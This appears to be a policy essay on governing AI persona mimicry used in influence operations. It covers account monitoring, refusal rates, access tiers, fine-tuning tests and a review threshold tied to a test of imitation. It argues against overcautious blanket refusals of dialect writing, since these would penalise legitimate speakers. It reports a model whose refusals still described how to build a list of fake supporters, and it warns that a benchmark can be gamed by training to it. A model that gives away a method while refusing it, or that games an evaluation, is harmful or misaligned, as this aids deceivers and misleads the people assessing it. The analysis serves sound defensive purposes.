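Deception is easier to recognise across many requests than in a single one. A person who asks for one complaint by a retired Akron resident may be writing a play, but that is unlikely if they ask for 300 short complaints about the same levy, each from a different resident. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that requested content criticising American tariffs and specified that it must include only President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. That instruction showed the operators' purpose more clearly than the style of any one comment could.

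The companies already monitor their users. Google says in its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it combines automated systems with human review. Anthropic can warn users, slow their access or close their accounts, and forbids them to coordinate misuse across several accounts.

Monitoring raises privacy concerns because it lets a company examine drafts that users never meant anyone else to read. False alarms are also likely when most users are innocent. An advertising agency or a researcher simulating survey respondents may request hundreds of personas for good reasons. If the monitor flagged text simply for using a dialect, people who speak that dialect would face extra scrutiny.

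A company can reduce these harms by looking for bulk requests, linked accounts and instructions to hide an origin, and ignoring dialect. Staff can review a case before closing an account, and OpenAI lets users appeal. None of this helps when an operator runs a downloaded model, but social media platforms can still look for linked accounts.

### Refusing some requests

A refusal can stop misuse before the model writes any text. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) adds that the same user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about a wider set of covert operations. The user still sought ChatGPT's help after the refusal, and the operations apparently continued.

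Anthropic also tested refusals with 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests about elections. Mythos 5.1 handled 99.67% of the harmful ones safely and refused none of the harmless ones. In longer conversations, where users could rephrase a request, it responded appropriately 90% of the time. In one case, a user kept asking for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept refusing, but its refusals described how someone could construct such a list.

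Refusing every request to write as a member of a group would be much cruder. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 10,000 requests for text in a dialect are meant to deceive. A blanket refusal would block those 20 along with 9,980 legitimate requests, including some from speakers of African American English who wanted help with a post in their own voice. It would treat their ordinary language as a sign of fraud. It would also worsen an existing problem, since models already tend to replace the dialect with standard English.

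Such a rule would not even stop a patient operator, who could ask for dialogue in a novel and post it as a comment. Supporters of refusals can reply that the model can help with part of a request. When a user asked for a scene in which a character makes a deceptive phone call about polling places, Mythos 5.1 helped with the scene but withheld the call's script, which would have worked equally well outside the novel.

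A sensible rule would have the model refuse when a user gives an explicit plan to deceive or asks for a crowd of fake supporters. To check that the rule does not penalise dialect speakers, a company could send the model the same harmless requests in standard English and in several dialects, then compare the refusal rates. Anthropic's figure for harmless election requests does not separate them by dialect, so it cannot rule out a difference in refusal rates.

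### Limits on access

Anthropic already offers different levels of access to one model. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. A company could similarly restrict the services most useful for persona mimicry. The best candidate is fine-tuning on other people's writing, which made imitations harder to detect in several experiments and helped a small Llama model pass as people's acquaintances. Ordinary users could still request a character or dialect in a prompt.

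Vetting works less well for writing than for biology, though, because a first-time novelist or a community group that wants a chatbot in its own dialect may lack the credentials that a laboratory can show. A company could avoid most of this problem by asking only for proof that the people whose writing will be used have consented. Earlier restrictions were broader. OpenAI's list of policy changes includes a February 2021 clarification that developers could not build tweet generators, a rule that would now prohibit many harmless products.

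Open-weight models are harder to govern because anyone can download them, fine-tune them privately, and remove their safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Limits on a hosted model may send operators to a downloadable one. These limits could still delay or inconvenience less skilled operators, but the benefit shrinks as downloadable models improve.

Before releasing a downloadable model, the developer should test what it can do after fine-tuning, because outsiders will be able to fine-tune it. Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service should do the same. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised OpenAI's 2025 framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Without those tests, a developer could miss the version of a model that mimics personas most convincingly.

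### A formal risk threshold

A threshold commits a company in advance to act on a test result that it might otherwise be tempted to explain away before a launch. It can also prompt action before harm appears, which matters because persona mimicry could combine with other abilities, such as running hundreds of accounts, in ways that no published case has yet shown. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI removing persuasion from its framework. He considered it a strength of the original framework that it included persuasion, and wrote that similar frameworks at other laboratories did not at the time.

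The case against a threshold is that nobody has shown how much harm better imitation causes, whereas thresholds for biological weapons or hacking concern much clearer routes to disaster. Any specific number of points would also be somewhat arbitrary. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk category.

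These objections count more against a threshold that blocks a release than against one that requires further study. For example, a company could commit to a review whenever the lower end of the 95% interval for the model's advantage exceeds 10 points in two or more groups. The model in the worked example would not trigger a review, because its interval starts at 5 points. With 750 judgements of each kind and the same pass rates, the interval would start at almost 10. The company would therefore have to fix the number of judgements in advance, so that it could not avoid a review by running a smaller test.

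Google DeepMind's tracked levels would suit this purpose better than its critical ones because they are for less extreme risks. A review could lead the company to increase monitoring or delay offering fine-tuning, without requiring it to treat every convincing impersonation as a potential catastrophe.

A published test could also become a training target. Developers might train a model to pass it so that they can advertise more natural writing, or the test texts might end up in the training data by accident. Operators could use the judges' decisions to teach a model which imitations work. The score might then rise without the model becoming more authentic, as happened when *DiaLLM*'s training raised a classifier's dialect score but not the amount of dialect readers could recognise. Worse, the model might become better at deceiving insiders.

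Secrecy would prevent some of this but would also stop outsiders from checking the company's work. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, pass rates and intervals, and keep the authentic texts, prompts and individual judgements private. An independent organisation could hold the private material, collect new texts for each generation of models and give outside researchers supervised access. This would prevent developers from training on the answers, though they could still train for the general skill.
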